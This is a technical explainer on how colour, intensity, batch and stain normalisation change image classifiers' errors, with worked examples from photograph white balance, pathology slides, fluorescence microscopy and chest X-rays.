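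## How normalisation changes the mistakes made on photographs

When a camera misjudges the colour of the light, its white balancing gives the whole photograph an orange or blue tint. In *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, Afifi and Brown (2019) measured how many extra mistakes these tints cause and whether correcting the colours prevents them.

### Wrong white balance and its correction

ImageNet contains few badly tinted photographs because people tend to discard them, so Afifi and Brown made their own. They started with 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each with ten other versions that combined five white-balance settings with two camera styles. For each version, they fitted a formula that predicts the new colours from the old ones:

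new colour = M × (R, G, B, RG, RB, GB, R², G², B²)

M is a table of 27 numbers. To tint an ImageNet photograph, their software found the 25 photographs with the most similar colours and averaged their tables, giving closer matches more weight. The formula needs squares and products because cameras alter the colours again after white balancing, and the grey-world method's three multipliers can't reproduce those changes. In one set of examples, AlexNet mislabelled tinted pictures of dogs both before and after a grey-world correction.

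The software produced 491,010 versions of ImageNet's validation photographs. Six networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-101, lost between 10.2 and 11.2 percentage points of accuracy on them. A strong tint probably lowers accuracy by more than these averages, because one of the five settings is usually close to the correct one.

Afifi and Brown then tested real camera processing. They collected 518 unprocessed camera files of CIFAR-10 objects and produced 15,098 test pictures from them. The table gives AlexNet's accuracy. "Corrected" means that software had estimated and removed the tint.

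| Training pictures | Good white balance | Wrong white balance | Wrong, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2% | 73.4% | 77.2% |
| Corrected | 78.4% | 75.7% | 78.4% |
| Original and tinted copies | 79.9% | 78.8% | 78.7% |

Correcting only the test pictures recovered 3.8 of the 5.8 points lost. Correcting the training pictures too added another 1.2 points, perhaps because the training and test pictures then matched. But it lost 0.8 points on pictures that already had good colours. Training on tinted copies worked at least as well, and no pictures had to be corrected when the classifier was used.

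On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories of small photographs, training with tinted copies had a clearer drawback. It raised AlexNet's accuracy on tinted test pictures from 52.6% to 67.0%, but lowered it on the original ones from 76.8% to 73.5%. The gain somewhat overstates the benefit, because the same software tinted the training and test pictures. The loss may come from categories such as apples and oranges, which a network could confuse if it has learned to rely less on colour.

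These experiments measured accuracy, not how much the networks relied on colour. Correcting the test pictures can't reduce that reliance, since the network doesn't change. The correction helps because it makes the colours resemble those in training again.

A more recent method for CLIP also corrects pictures at test time. It tries different versions of a picture and keeps the one that large pretrained models score as most typical. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) reports that this raised accuracy by 9.9% under colour shifts and 4.1% under contrast shifts. The method did no better than methods trained specifically to correct colours.

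### When the unusual colour belongs to the object

White-balance correction should leave a yellow aubergine yellow, because the colour comes from the aubergine, not the light. *Attributes Should Come from Images, Not Class Names* (2026) tested CLIP on fruit and vegetables in unexpected colours. The researchers searched the web for phrases such as "purple lemon", combining 37 categories with 9 colours, and removed irrelevant pictures by hand. A CLIP model based on ResNet-50 classified 81.0% of the standard test pictures correctly, but only 51.3% of the unusually coloured ones. It tended to confuse a yellow aubergine with other yellow things, such as lemons.

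This test comes closer to measuring reliance on colour. The paper attributes the whole drop to colour, but pictures found by searching for "purple lemon" may also differ in style or setting. Recolouring the standard test pictures would isolate the effect of colour.

The opposite mistake is to ignore colour when the task needs it. *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (2026) found this in models that control robots. The researchers trained one model in the ordinary way and another with varied lighting, then gave both greyscale pictures. The ordinary model's success rate fell almost to zero, while the other succeeded in 89.8% of trials on one set of tasks. The training tasks rarely required telling apart objects of the same shape by colour, so the second model learned to do without colour. Ignoring colour helps under a coloured spotlight, but not when the robot has to pick the red cup instead of the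 blue one.

### Different preparation in training and in use

Resizing is a smaller but more common source of mismatch than white balance. In the *SysNoise* tests described earlier, changing only the resizing method after training lowered ResNet-50's overall accuracy by less than 2 points. The effect on particular categories can be larger, especially for those that depend on fine texture.

The effect of a mismatch depends on which values it changes. Stracke and colleagues, who subtract blurred copies from a picture to leave only local contrast, also tested networks on pictures with the values closest to zero set to zero. Networks trained on complete contrast pictures did about as well when 60–70% of the values were removed this way, while networks trained on ordinary colour pictures got steadily worse as more values in those pictures were removed. A value near zero in a contrast picture means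 that the pixel closely resembles its surroundings, so setting it to zero changes little. In a standardised colour picture, it means that the colour is near the average, and replacing it can erase differences between surfaces.

### Keeping only local contrast

Most of Stracke and colleagues' tests were on street scenes, but they also trained ConvNeXt-Tiny, a small convolutional network, to classify CIFAR-100. They tested it on CIFAR-100-C, a version of the test set with the same kinds of damage as ImageNet-C. Contrast preprocessing made the network more robust to most kinds of damage, but not to impulse noise (stray black or white pixels), some kinds of blur, elastic distortion, pixelation or JPEG compression. When they also trained the network with CutMix, preprocessing helped with impulse noise and pixelation too.

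Part of the explanation may be that subtracting blurred copies strengthens fine patterns, such as JPEG marks and stray pixels, relative to broad ones. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the network became more robust to Gaussian noise, which also adds fine patterns.

The street-scene results show that removing colour can matter more than extracting contrast. The networks labelled every pixel by category, such as road or car. The score for each category is the area where the prediction and the correct answer overlap, divided by the area that either covers. The table gives the average score across categories, as a percentage, for a small network trained only on clear daytime pictures.

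| Input | Clear day | Night | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 59.1 | 10.8 | 36.1 | 32.2 | 25.3 |
| Colour, local contrast only | 59.6 | 15.7 | 38.8 | 33.7 | 27.0 |
| Greyscale | 59.1 | 18.9 | 47.2 | 37.1 | 34.7 |
| Greyscale, local contrast only | 59.5 | 20.2 | 44.9 | 33.9 | 31.9 |

Greyscale alone produced most of the improvement at night and did best in fog, rain and snow. Stracke and colleagues acknowledge that, in the other networks they tested, greyscale alone also did better at night than greyscale with contrast extraction.

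Stronger networks gained less from preprocessing, or did worse with it. The results include clear losses in fog and snow, although the paper describes a benefit across architectures in those conditions. For SegFormer, a transformer, even the best of the three kinds of contrast preprocessing lowered the score from 63.7 to 57.8 in fog and from 46.9 to 42.6 in snow. InternImage, the best network in the comparison, fell from 84.1 to 81.4 in fog and from 74.2 to 71.2 in snow. Removing broad differences in brightness and colour may do more harm to a network that already handles fog well.

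Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Network Learning via Inverse Scale Variational Sparsification*, take nearly the opposite approach and remove small differences between neighbouring pixels. Their software finds connected regions with only minor variation and gives every pixel in a region the region's average value. For example, the row 10, 12, 11, 80, 82, 81 could become 11, 11, 11, 81, 81, 81, which keeps the large step in the middle and removes the small differences on either side. They report better robustness to noise, adversarial changes and low resolution. The smoothing would also remove the grain of a fabric or the fine pattern of an animal's fur, so a classifier could make fewer mistakes on noisy pictures but more between categories that differ mainly in texture.

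Neither paper tested whether its method made networks rely less on a shortcut. Contrast preprocessing could help in the dark just by making night pictures look more like daytime ones, and a network that recognised cars by the road beneath them could still be using the road.

### Removing low frequencies when texture defines the category

*Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* measures reliance on shortcuts as well as accuracy. It covers tasks in which texture largely defines the category, such as recognising types of tissue, fabric or ground surface. Low frequencies in these pictures often come from shading or the camera, while the useful patterns are finer.

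The software split each colour channel into waves, as JPEG does, but over the whole picture instead of small blocks. The researchers grouped the waves into components, from coarse to fine. The first component is the average brightness, and the second has two waves, one that makes one side of the picture brighter and one that makes the top brighter. They set the coarsest components to zero in both the training and test pictures, and trained a new ResNet-50 for each number of components removed. Removing only the first component is the same as subtracting each channel's average, which is one of the two steps in per-image standardisation. For fabrics, they removed 17 components, or 153 of the 50,176 waves in a channel (0.3%).

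This small change raised accuracy on the ordinary test by up to 10% on the texture tasks, but only 0.6% on CIFAR-10. ResNet-50's accuracy on tissue rose from 84% to 88%. Filtering can't add information, so the networks must have learned to use the finer patterns better once the coarse ones were gone. The researchers also standardised each filtered collection with its own mean and spread. If filtering reduced the spread of pixel values from 60 to 20, for example, standardising this way would make the remaining detail three times as strong in the network's input.

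The effect of filtering on damaged pictures depended on the kind of damage. Light fog, which mostly changes low frequencies, lowered the accuracy of ordinary networks by up to 70%. Filtering raised accuracy in fog by up to 40%. Under blur, filtering improved some networks and made others worse, because blur weakens the fine patterns that they now depended on. In two tests on photographs of familiar objects in new settings, filtering improved accuracy by 8% and 4%. It also made networks for satellite and galaxy pictures 3–7% more accurate on damaged pictures, but about 1% less accurate on ordinary ones.

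The researchers measured how much the networks relied on each component by removing one at a time from the test pictures and recording how much accuracy fell. Networks trained on unfiltered textures depended mainly on a few low frequencies. For ground surfaces, average brightness alone contributed 28%, which rose to 47% when the researchers shrank the pictures to a quarter of their width. Networks trained on filtered pictures depended on a wider range of frequencies.

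The figure for average brightness may be too high. Removing average brightness from the test pictures alone shifts every pixel value away from the values used in training, which could cause errors even if brightness carried no information about the category. Replacing each picture's average brightness with that of another picture would be a fairer test. The gains from retraining don't have this problem, because the training and test pictures received the same treatment.

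The same doubt applies to some of the results for pretrained networks, which the researchers left unchanged apart from a new final layer. With low frequencies removed, DINOv2 improved by up to 1.5% on ordinary ground pictures and 4% on damaged ones, while CLIP's accuracy dropped sharply. The researchers conclude that CLIP is heavily biased towards low frequencies, but its accuracy may also have dropped because it had not been trained on pictures filtered in this way.

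### Batch normalisation

Many networks also normalise the values between their layers. Batch normalisation does this separately for each channel, which contains one learned feature's values at every position in the picture:

h′ = γ(h − m) / √(v + ε) + β

Here h is a value in the channel, and m and v are the channel's mean and variance. The network learns γ and β, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. During training, the software calculates m and v from the current batch of pictures. After training, it normally uses stored averages of the training values of m and v, so a picture's label does not depend on the other pictures in its batch.

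Stored averages can be wrong for a new kind of picture. Suppose a channel had a mean of 4 and a spread of 2 in training. Leaving out γ and β, values of 2 and 6 then become −1 and +1. If fog halves every value and adds 3, those values become 4 and 6, which the stored averages turn into 0 and +1. But in the foggy pictures the channel has a mean of 5 and a spread of 1. If the software uses those instead, it gets −1 and +1 again.

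In 2020, Steffen Schneider and colleagues proposed updating the averages in this way to make networks more robust to damaged pictures. A small batch gives unreliable estimates, so the software can mix the old and new values:

m = (N m_train + n m_new) / (N + n)

and likewise for v. Here n is the number of new pictures, and N is how many pictures the training averages count as. With N = 16 and n = 48, the mean in the fog example is 4.75 and the spread is 1.32, so the two values become −0.57 and +0.94. The correction is incomplete but less sensitive to an unusual batch. When N is zero, the software uses only the new pictures, an approach that Zachary Nado and colleagues studied the same year.

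Recalculating the batch normalisation statistics can also repair a mistake in input normalisation. Suppose an engineer forgets to standardise pictures for a ResNet-50. ImageNet's standard deviations for the three colour channels are all close to 0.226, so every first-layer value shrinks to about 0.226 of its normal size and shifts by a constant. If the batch normalisation directly after this layer uses a recalculated mean and standard deviation, it removes the shift and restores the size, apart from small errors at the image borders and between colours. With the stored statistics, the low contrast would pass on to later layers.

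*Counterbalancing Teacher* (Asgari Taghanaki, Gholami and colleagues, 2022) points out two practical limits of the method. It needs extra pictures from the new conditions, which are not always available and must have the same kind of damage as the ones the network will classify. It also needs a network with batch normalisation, and most vision transformers use other kinds of normalisation.

Researchers have therefore tried other ways to adapt CLIP to new pictures. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) reports results for a method that adjusts the text prompt for each picture. The average score across 15 kinds of damage barely changed, from 25.51 to 25.55, because losses on three kinds offset gains on the other 12. The scores for those three, Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, fell from 13–14 to 9–10.

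### When the mix of categories changes

A channel's average can change because the imaging has changed or because the pictures show different things. Updating the averages removes both kinds of change. For example, a channel that responds to snow might average 2 for snow scenes and 0.75 for other scenes. If 20% of the training pictures show snow, the overall mean is 1. The table shows what happens when the software takes its averages only from the new batch, assuming that values within each kind of scene have a spread of 0.5.

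| Snow scenes in the batch | Batch mean | Average snow scene becomes | Average other scene becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.00 | +1.41 | −0.35 |
| 50% | 1.38 | +0.78 | −0.78 |
| 100% | 2.00 | 0 | none in the batch |
| 0% | 0.75 | none in the batch | 0 |

Normalisation removes the channel's average evidence for snow when every photograph in the batch is a snow scene, and the evidence against snow when none is. The same photograph can therefore get a different label depending on which other photographs are in its batch.

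This is a realistic risk for camera traps. A camera on a mountain may photograph only snow scenes for weeks, or the same herd hundreds of times in one night. Mixing in the training averages reduces the problem but also weakens the correction for fog or a new lens. A larger batch helps only if its mix of categories is close to the one in training. Researchers can check for the problem by putting the same picture in batches with different mixes and counting how often its label changes.

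### Does batch normalisation favour shortcuts?

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues argue that batch normalisation also affects which cues a network learns by favouring features that vary little, which tend to be specific to the training collection. They prove a version of this for linear models with more features than training examples, where many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly. Of these settings, ordinary training finds the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

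If two cues always match a label y of +1 or −1, one with a value of 2y and the other 0.5y, a linear model that outputs the label exactly must have weights satisfying 2w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1. Without normalisation, the smallest such weights are 0.47 and 0.12, and the weaker cue provides only 6% of the output. Dividing each cue by its spread first makes them equally strong, so each provides half. Input standardisation can cause the same rebalancing. In the linear model, the effect disappears when there are enough training examples to leave only one solution. The researchers conjecture that the effect also occurs in deep networks.

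To test reliance directly, they also trained networks to tell handwritten 2s from 3s, with a red and a blue square added to every 3. They then tested the networks with both squares, one square or none. The network with batch normalisation relied on the squares, while the one without it remained accurate when they were missing. Across a range of other networks, removing batch normalisation reduced errors on damaged and unfamiliar pictures but increased them on ordinary ones.

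The test with squares is good evidence that batch normalisation can increase reliance on a shortcut, but it doesn't fit the theory well. The theory concerns features that vary little over the whole collection. The squares look the same in every 3 but are missing from every 2, so their pixels vary a lot. Some other effect of batch normalisation on training may explain the result.

### Normalising each picture inside the network

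Instance normalisation uses the same formula as batch normalisation but calculates m and v from each picture alone. Researchers often use it in style transfer. It removes some of the style information in the averages G_ab from the cue-conflict experiment. Ignoring γ and β, every feature has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 after instance normalisation, so G_aa, the average of a feature's square, is 1 for every picture and no longer reflects the feature's overall strength. The entries for pairs of different features can still vary, so they keep part of the style.

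Instance normalisation can also remove useful evidence. Suppose a channel responds to stripes, with values of 8, 10 and 12 at three places on a zebra and 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 on a horse with faint markings. Instance normalisation turns both sets into −1.22, 0 and 1.22. In 2018, Hyeonseob Nam and Hyo-Eun Kim proposed a compromise in which the network learns how much batch and instance normalisation to use. Afifi and Brown note that Nam and Kim did not test it on white-balance errors.

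Elavarthi, Lee and Ralescu (2023), in *On the Ability of CNNs to Extract Color-Invariant Intensity-Based Features*, compared how these methods handle colour changes. They trained small convolutional networks only on green handwritten digits, then tested the networks on digits in a single colour (red, green or blue) and on digits with a band of each colour. Layer normalisation, the third method in the table, usually rescales all of a picture's channels together, which preserves their relative strengths.

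| Normalisation | Green digits | One random colour | Three coloured bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | 99% | 40% | 21% |
| Instance | 99% | 50% | 43% |
| Layer | 99% | 56% | 47% |

A third of the digits in the middle test were green. Assuming the networks classified these as well as before, their accuracy on the red and blue digits was about 10% with batch normalisation (no better than guessing), 25% with instance normalisation and 35% with layer normalisation. The ranking was the same on pictures of clothing.

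The test measures how much the networks' answers depend on colour, but colour was not a shortcut here, because every training digit was green and so colour could not predict the label. The red and blue values were always zero in training, so the networks could not learn to use them. When Elavarthi and colleagues instead trained the batch-normalised network on digits in all three colours, one colour per digit, it scored 99% on the middle test and 97% on the coloured bands. Varying the colours in training therefore helped far more than changing the normalisation method.

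## Colour and intensity normalisation in medical images

In the experiment with green digits, colour carried no information about the right answer, so a network could safely ignore it. In medical images, colour and brightness can be signs of disease, but they also depend on how a hospital made the image. Most research on this problem concerns pathology slides, which are thin slices of tissue that a laboratory stains and scans. The standard stain combines the dyes haematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the material around them pink.

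### Why a slide reveals its hospital

*The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) traces the differences between hospitals' slides to several steps in preparing and digitising them. Some laboratories freeze the tissue and others preserve it in formalin and wax, and these methods leave different marks. The strength and shade of the colours depend on each dye's recipe and how long the slide spends in it. The scanner's calibration and magnification also affect the image, and saving the file can add compression marks, like those that networks detect in ordinary photographs. Hospitals also treat different patients, so some of the differences are biological.

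The signature becomes a shortcut when the hospital predicts the diagnosis. Howard and colleagues studied The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public collection with more than 20,000 slide images from many hospitals. Among the hospitals that sent at least 20 breast cancer slides, only two had a majority of patients whose disease progressed within three years. A network that recognised those two hospitals could predict progression without using the tumour. One of the two, Christiana Healthcare, was also the hospital whose slides a network could separate most clearly from the rest.

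### Stain normalisation, step by step

Stain normalisation changes a slide's colours to match those of a reference slide. A widely used method, which Macenko and colleagues published in 2009, starts from the way dyes absorb light. If one layer of dye lets through half the light, two layers let through a quarter. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Stain Normalization for Cross-Domain Medical Histology*, write this law for each colour channel in a form equivalent to

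I = I₀ exp(−(a_H s_H + a_E s_E))

Here I₀ is the light that enters the slide and I is the light that comes out. The amounts of haematoxylin and eosin at that pixel are a_H and a_E, and s_H and s_E measure how strongly each dye absorbs that colour. Taking logarithms turns the law into a sum:

−ln(I / I₀) = a_H s_H + a_E s_E

The left side is the absorption, which the software can calculate from the pixel. In the invented example below, the entering light has a value of 255.

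| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 133 | 81 | 180 |
| Absorption | 0.65 | 1.15 | 0.35 |
| One unit of haematoxylin absorbs | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| One unit of eosin absorbs | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

The software has to find the last two rows from the slide itself. It treats each pixel's three absorption values as a point in three-dimensional space. All mixtures of the two dyes lie on one plane, so the software finds the plane that best fits the points. It takes the directions near the two edges of the cloud of points as the dyes, then solves for the amount of each dye in each pixel. This pixel contains 1 unit of haematoxylin and 0.5 units of eosin (0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.65 for red, and likewise for the other channels).

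Next, the software scales the amounts of each dye so that the slide's strongest staining matches the reference's. *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology* (Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues, 2026) measures strong staining as the value that 95% of pixels stay below. If this value for haematoxylin is 2.0 on the slide and 1.5 on the reference, the software multiplies all haematoxylin amounts by 0.75. If the values for eosin are 1.0 and 1.2, the software multiplies all eosin amounts by 1.2. The pixel now has 0.75 units of haematoxylin and 0.6 of eosin. Finally, the software puts these amounts back into the law with the reference's dye colours. If those colours are (0.7, 0.6, 0.3) for haematoxylin and (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) for eosin, the new pixel is (142, 95, 181).

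The older Reinhard method does not model how stains absorb light. It converts the image to lightness and colour channels, then matches each channel's mean and standard deviation to those of a reference image. This amounts to standardising each image and then applying a fixed shift and rescaling, so a slide's contents affect its own normalisation, a weakness of all per-image standardisation.

The separation also assumes that two dyes produce all the colour. Xu and colleagues tested Macenko's method on blood smears, which have a different stain and also contain red haemoglobin. A program for finding malaria parasites had an average precision of 91.0 out of 100 without normalisation and 72.0 with it. The same method raised a ResNet-18's accuracy at a new hospital from 85.2% to 95.9% on Camelyon17, which contains lymph-node slides from five hospitals, stained with the standard two dyes.

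### Recognising the hospital after normalisation

In 2021, Howard and colleagues tested whether normalisation removes the hospital signature. They trained a convolutional network to identify the source of TCGA slides for six kinds of cancer and measured its performance by AUROC, the chance that a slide from a given hospital gets a higher score for that hospital than a slide from elsewhere. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Without normalisation, the network's AUROC was between 0.964 and 0.998. With each form of colour normalisation, the average AUROC stayed above 0.85 for every cancer. Greyscale conversion lowered it most.

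Patient mix explains little of this. A network given only clinical facts about the patients, such as tumour stage, averaged 0.623. Texture measures also still differed between hospitals after normalisation, which makes sense because the method changes the colour of each pixel but not the sharpness of the scan.

Howard and colleagues then checked how much the signature inflates results. They trained networks to predict 58 patient and tumour characteristics, first with each hospital's slides in both the training and test sets, and then with whole hospitals held out. Holding out hospitals lowered AUROC by 0.069 on average and by up to 0.291. It also left 20 of the 56 characteristics that had seemed predictable no longer predictable.

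Two years later, *Biased data, biased AI* reported a similar result for more than 140 hospitals. Simple classifiers identified a slide's source with 70% accuracy using features from a network trained on everyday photographs, and with over 86% accuracy using features from a network trained to identify cancer types in TCGA. The second network may have learned the signatures because they helped it predict the cancer type, or it may have been better at detecting fine detail in tissue.

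### Foundation models

Pathologists' software now increasingly relies on foundation models, which are large networks trained on huge numbers of slide patches, usually without diagnoses. Researchers keep the network frozen and train a small classifier on its features. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 patches that covered five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch they found the 50 others with the most similar features, and calculated

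robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

with both counts added up over all the patches. If 30 of a patch's neighbours show the same cancer and 40 come from the same centre, its ratio is 0.75. Only one model, Virchow2, had an index above 1, at 1.2. Other scores ranged from 0.74 for Phikon-v2 to 0.93 for UNI2-h and the original Virchow. Each slide supplied ten patches, and neighbours from the same slide count in both parts of the ratio, which pulls it towards 1. The real imbalance may therefore be larger.

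They also traced how the signature causes errors. They predicted each test patch's cancer type by a majority vote among the most similar training patches, then examined the wrong votes in the misclassified cases. If centres made no difference, 20% of those votes would come from the same centre as the test patch. For Phikon-v2's closest neighbours, more than 95% did. A simple classifier using that model's features identified the centre 99.3% of the time, but the cancer type only 83.0% of the time.

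A larger comparison, *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*, had a similar outcome. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), Kömen and colleagues tested 20 models on a different index, on which a fully robust model would score 1, and found scores from 0.463 to 0.877. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Normalising the stains and then correcting the features for differences between centres did not eliminate the drops in accuracy.

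Making the networks larger seems to help less. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026) compared twelve foundation models with ResNets under eleven realistic kinds of image change. The foundation models were more robust, but medium-sized ones did as well as the largest.

### Reversing the link between hospital and diagnosis

A model can contain a hospital signature without using it to make a diagnosis. In *Unveiling Institution-Specific Bias in Pathology Foundation Models* (later retitled *Beyond Diagnostic Performance*), Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether models use this signature by rearranging TCGA slides. In the harshest test, each hospital supplied only one diagnosis for training and only the other for testing, so a classifier that relied only on the hospital signature would get every test slide wrong.

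A classifier using features from a model called UNI told two soft-tissue cancers apart with 94.0% accuracy when hospitals and diagnoses were mixed, but only 22.4% in the reversed test. Guessing would give about 50%, so the classifier must have depended heavily on the hospital. Accuracy at predicting a mutation in brain tumours fell from 91.1% to 29.2%. Such complete links between hospital and diagnosis are rare, though Lin and colleagues point out that something similar could happen with rare diseases. When the training and test slides simply came from different hospitals, accuracy usually fell much less.

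Stain normalisation made a slide's source hospital harder to identify in five of six comparisons. For breast cancer slides from 13 hospitals, for example, accuracy in identifying the hospital from UNI's features fell from 67.5% to 50.0%. The effect on diagnosis was less consistent. The table gives three foundation models' accuracy in distinguishing types of kidney cancer before and after normalisation.

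| Test | UNI | Prov-GigaPath | Virchow |
|---|---|---|---|
| New hospitals | 89.7% → 89.2% | 71.6% → 73.0% | 78.1% → 87.9% |
| One diagnosis per hospital in training, then new hospitals | 81.6% → 82.6% | 69.0% → 69.1% | 80.1% → 82.0% |
| Link between hospital and diagnosis reversed | 72.2% → 58.9% | 52.1% → 63.9% | 52.6% → 57.2% |

Normalisation helped in seven of the nine cases, but UNI lost 13 points in the test where a hospital signature does the most harm. Lin and colleagues conclude that normalisation can't remove the whole signature. That is true, but it doesn't explain why removing part of the signature would make UNI worse. Normalisation may have weakened the evidence from the tissue more than the evidence from the hospital. Clear-cell kidney cancer, for instance, gets its name from its pale cells, and a rule that evens out the amount of dye could make them less distinctive. The table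 has no error margins, so some of the differences may also be chance.

How a model is trained seems to matter more consistently. Lin and colleagues trained two small vision transformers on the same slides, one with cancer labels and one without labels. The hospital could be identified more often from the features of the model trained without labels (79.3% against 68.4% for lung slides). They also tested CONCH, a model trained on pathology images with captions, which lost 3 points in the reversed test on lung cancers, compared with 15 for UNI.

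A simple classifier could still identify the hospital from CONCH's features in 63.0% of lung patches, compared with 59.1% for Prov-GigaPath and 52.0% for Virchow, although both of those models did worse in the reversed test. This is another case where a network's features contain information that has little effect on the diagnosis. Captions that describe the tissue may make the disease easier to identify from the features and so reduce a classifier's reliance on the hospital.

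### When normalisation changes more than colour

In *SemaNorm*, Chattoraj, Pratiher and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary stain normalisation also disturbs the content of a slide. They compared each patch's foundation-model features before and after normalisation using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two feature vectors point in the same direction. For the foundation model UNI, the similarity was 0.931 with Reinhard's method and 0.952 with Macenko's.

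A shift like this shows that the models respond to normalisation, but not whether they lost evidence about the hospital or about the disease. UNI's features contain the hospital signature, so removing the signature should change them. A method that left every patch untouched would score a perfect 1 but remove none of the signature.

Chattoraj and colleagues designed their own method, SemaNorm, to protect cells. They distort a patch's colours at random and train a small network to restore the original. The training loss has three parts:

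loss = difference in pixels + 0.5 × difference in foundation-model features + 0.5 × difference in the map of nuclei

A separate trained network produces the map of nuclei. If the restoring network blurs a nucleus or paints over it, the last part of the loss rises. The table compares the methods on patches from a hospital not used in training. It also shows, for another collection, how many nuclei a detection program found in the same places before and after normalisation.

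| Method | Accuracy at the new hospital | Nuclei matched |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | – |
| Reinhard | 83.2% | 84% |
| Macenko | 85.7% | 88% |
| SemaNorm | 91.6% | 94% |
| SemaNorm without the nuclei term | 89.2% | 87% |

The nuclei term apparently works as intended. The comparison with the older methods is less fair. They recolour each pixel in place and cannot move a nucleus, so the detection program probably missed nuclei because their colours had become unfamiliar or their edges fainter. The concern is more serious for methods that generate a new image, which Xu and colleagues warn can create false cell structures.

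The accuracies are also hard to compare across studies. Chattoraj and colleagues and Xu and colleagues both trained a ResNet-18 on Camelyon17, but Xu and colleagues got 95.9% with Macenko's method, higher than SemaNorm's score. Details such as the choice of reference slide and the training recipe may therefore matter as much as the choice of normaliser.

A model trained on normalised slides can also make errors on slides that haven't been normalised. *How Good is my Histopathology Vision-Language Foundation Model?* (2025) tested several models on patches from the same bowel cancer slides with and without Macenko normalisation, and performance was 2% to 12% lower without it. The study attributes this to training collections that consist mostly of normalised slides. The drop therefore comes from a mismatch between training and use, and doesn't show that normalised slides contain better evidence.

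A laboratory can check such effects before using a model. Schoenpflug and colleagues separated the dyes in test slides and recombined them to create versions of the same tissue with simulated pale, strong or differently coloured staining. They tested 306 models that detect microsatellite instability, a genetic feature of some bowel cancers, on slides from 738 patients. The difference between a model's best and worst AUROC across staining conditions ranged from 0.007 to 0.079. More accurate models were only slightly more stable (the correlation between a model's score and that difference was −0.22), so a model that scores well under one kind of staining may not perform as well under another.

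### Clipping and scaling in fluorescence microscopy

In fluorescence microscopy, laboratories attach glowing markers to particular proteins and record each marker in its own channel, so a pixel's brightness measures how much of that protein is present. In *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging*, Farndale, Henderson and colleagues (2025) trained networks without labels on 19-channel images of bowel cancer tissue. They then trained simple classifiers on the networks' features to distinguish four broad cell types and, in a separate task, three kinds of T cell.

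They compared unnormalised images with images normalised in two common ways. One gave each channel a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the other did the same after clipping the lowest and highest 5% of values in each channel. "New method" refers to their training method, which also makes the network learn from each channel separately.

| Task | Training | No normalisation | Standardised | Clipped, then standardised |
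|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell types | New method | 90.0% | 75.5% | 67.1% |
| Cell types | Ordinary | 88.2% | 59.4% | 72.9% |
| T cells | New method | 81.6% | 35.6% | 67.9% |
| T cells | Ordinary | 56.7% | 36.0% | 55.8% |

Both treatments lowered accuracy every time, as they did for a third training method. After standardisation alone, the networks were barely better than guessing (33%) at telling T cells apart.

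Farndale and colleagues suggest that a few very bright pixels are responsible. Suppose 98 pixels have values spread evenly from 0 to 10 and two have a value of 1,000. The standard deviation is then about 139, and standardisation squeezes the 98 ordinary values into the range from −0.18 to −0.11. Clipping removes the extreme values, and it recovered much of the loss for T cells. With the new method, however, it made the results for cell types worse, perhaps because some of the brightest pixels showed the marker that identified the cell.

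Standardisation shrinks every difference within a channel by the same factor, so the squeezing can't be the full explanation. Standardisation also changes the balance between channels. Farndale and colleagues found that the variance in some channels was a thousand times smaller than in the channel that shows DNA. Giving all channels the same standard deviation makes such a channel, including its background noise, roughly 30 times stronger relative to the DNA channel. If the software also calculated the mean and standard deviation separately for each cell's image, it would have removed differences in the overall amount of each protein, which defined the cell types.

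### Exposure and contrast in chest X-rays

Chest X-rays have no colour, but their brightness is similarly ambiguous. Farndale and colleagues note that a slight change in brightness can indicate disease, but brightness also depends on the exposure, the machine's processing and the range of values that the software maps from black to white. These settings can become shortcuts because hospitals often use portable machines for patients too ill to go to the X-ray room. A network could then learn to associate the look of a portable X-ray with disease.

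Per-image standardisation would remove many of these differences, but it could also remove the signs of disease. In the simplified example below, the lungs fill half the picture and denser tissue, which appears brighter, fills the rest.

| Picture | Lungs | Other tissue | After standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy chest | 60 | 180 | −1, +1 |
| Fluid in both lungs | 100 | 180 | −1, +1 |
| Healthy chest, low-contrast setting | 100 | 180 | −1, +1 |

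The second and third pictures are identical before normalisation, so a network would need other evidence to distinguish the fluid from the setting. After standardisation, the healthy chest looks the same as well. Real X-rays contain many more brightness levels, and fluid rarely spreads so evenly, so some evidence would remain. A patch of pneumonia in one lung would still stand out from the other lung. The risk is greatest for disease that changes the whole picture in much the same way as the machine's settings do. Giving the network those settings as extra inputs could help it separate the disease from their effects, though the settings could also become a shortcut.

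### Colour as a signature and as a sign of disease

The same ambiguity affects stained slides. The amount of dye in a nucleus depends on how strongly the laboratory stains and how much dye the tissue takes up. Suppose tumour nuclei take up 1.5 times as much haematoxylin as healthy ones. Healthy nuclei from a laboratory that stains 1.5 times as strongly would then look as dark as tumour nuclei from the other laboratory. Scaling every patch to the same maximum removes both the laboratory's effect and the tumour's, so the classifier can still use the size and arrangement of the nuclei but not their darkness. Measuring the maximum over a whole slide that contains both tissues would preserve the difference between them, unless tumour fills most of the slide.

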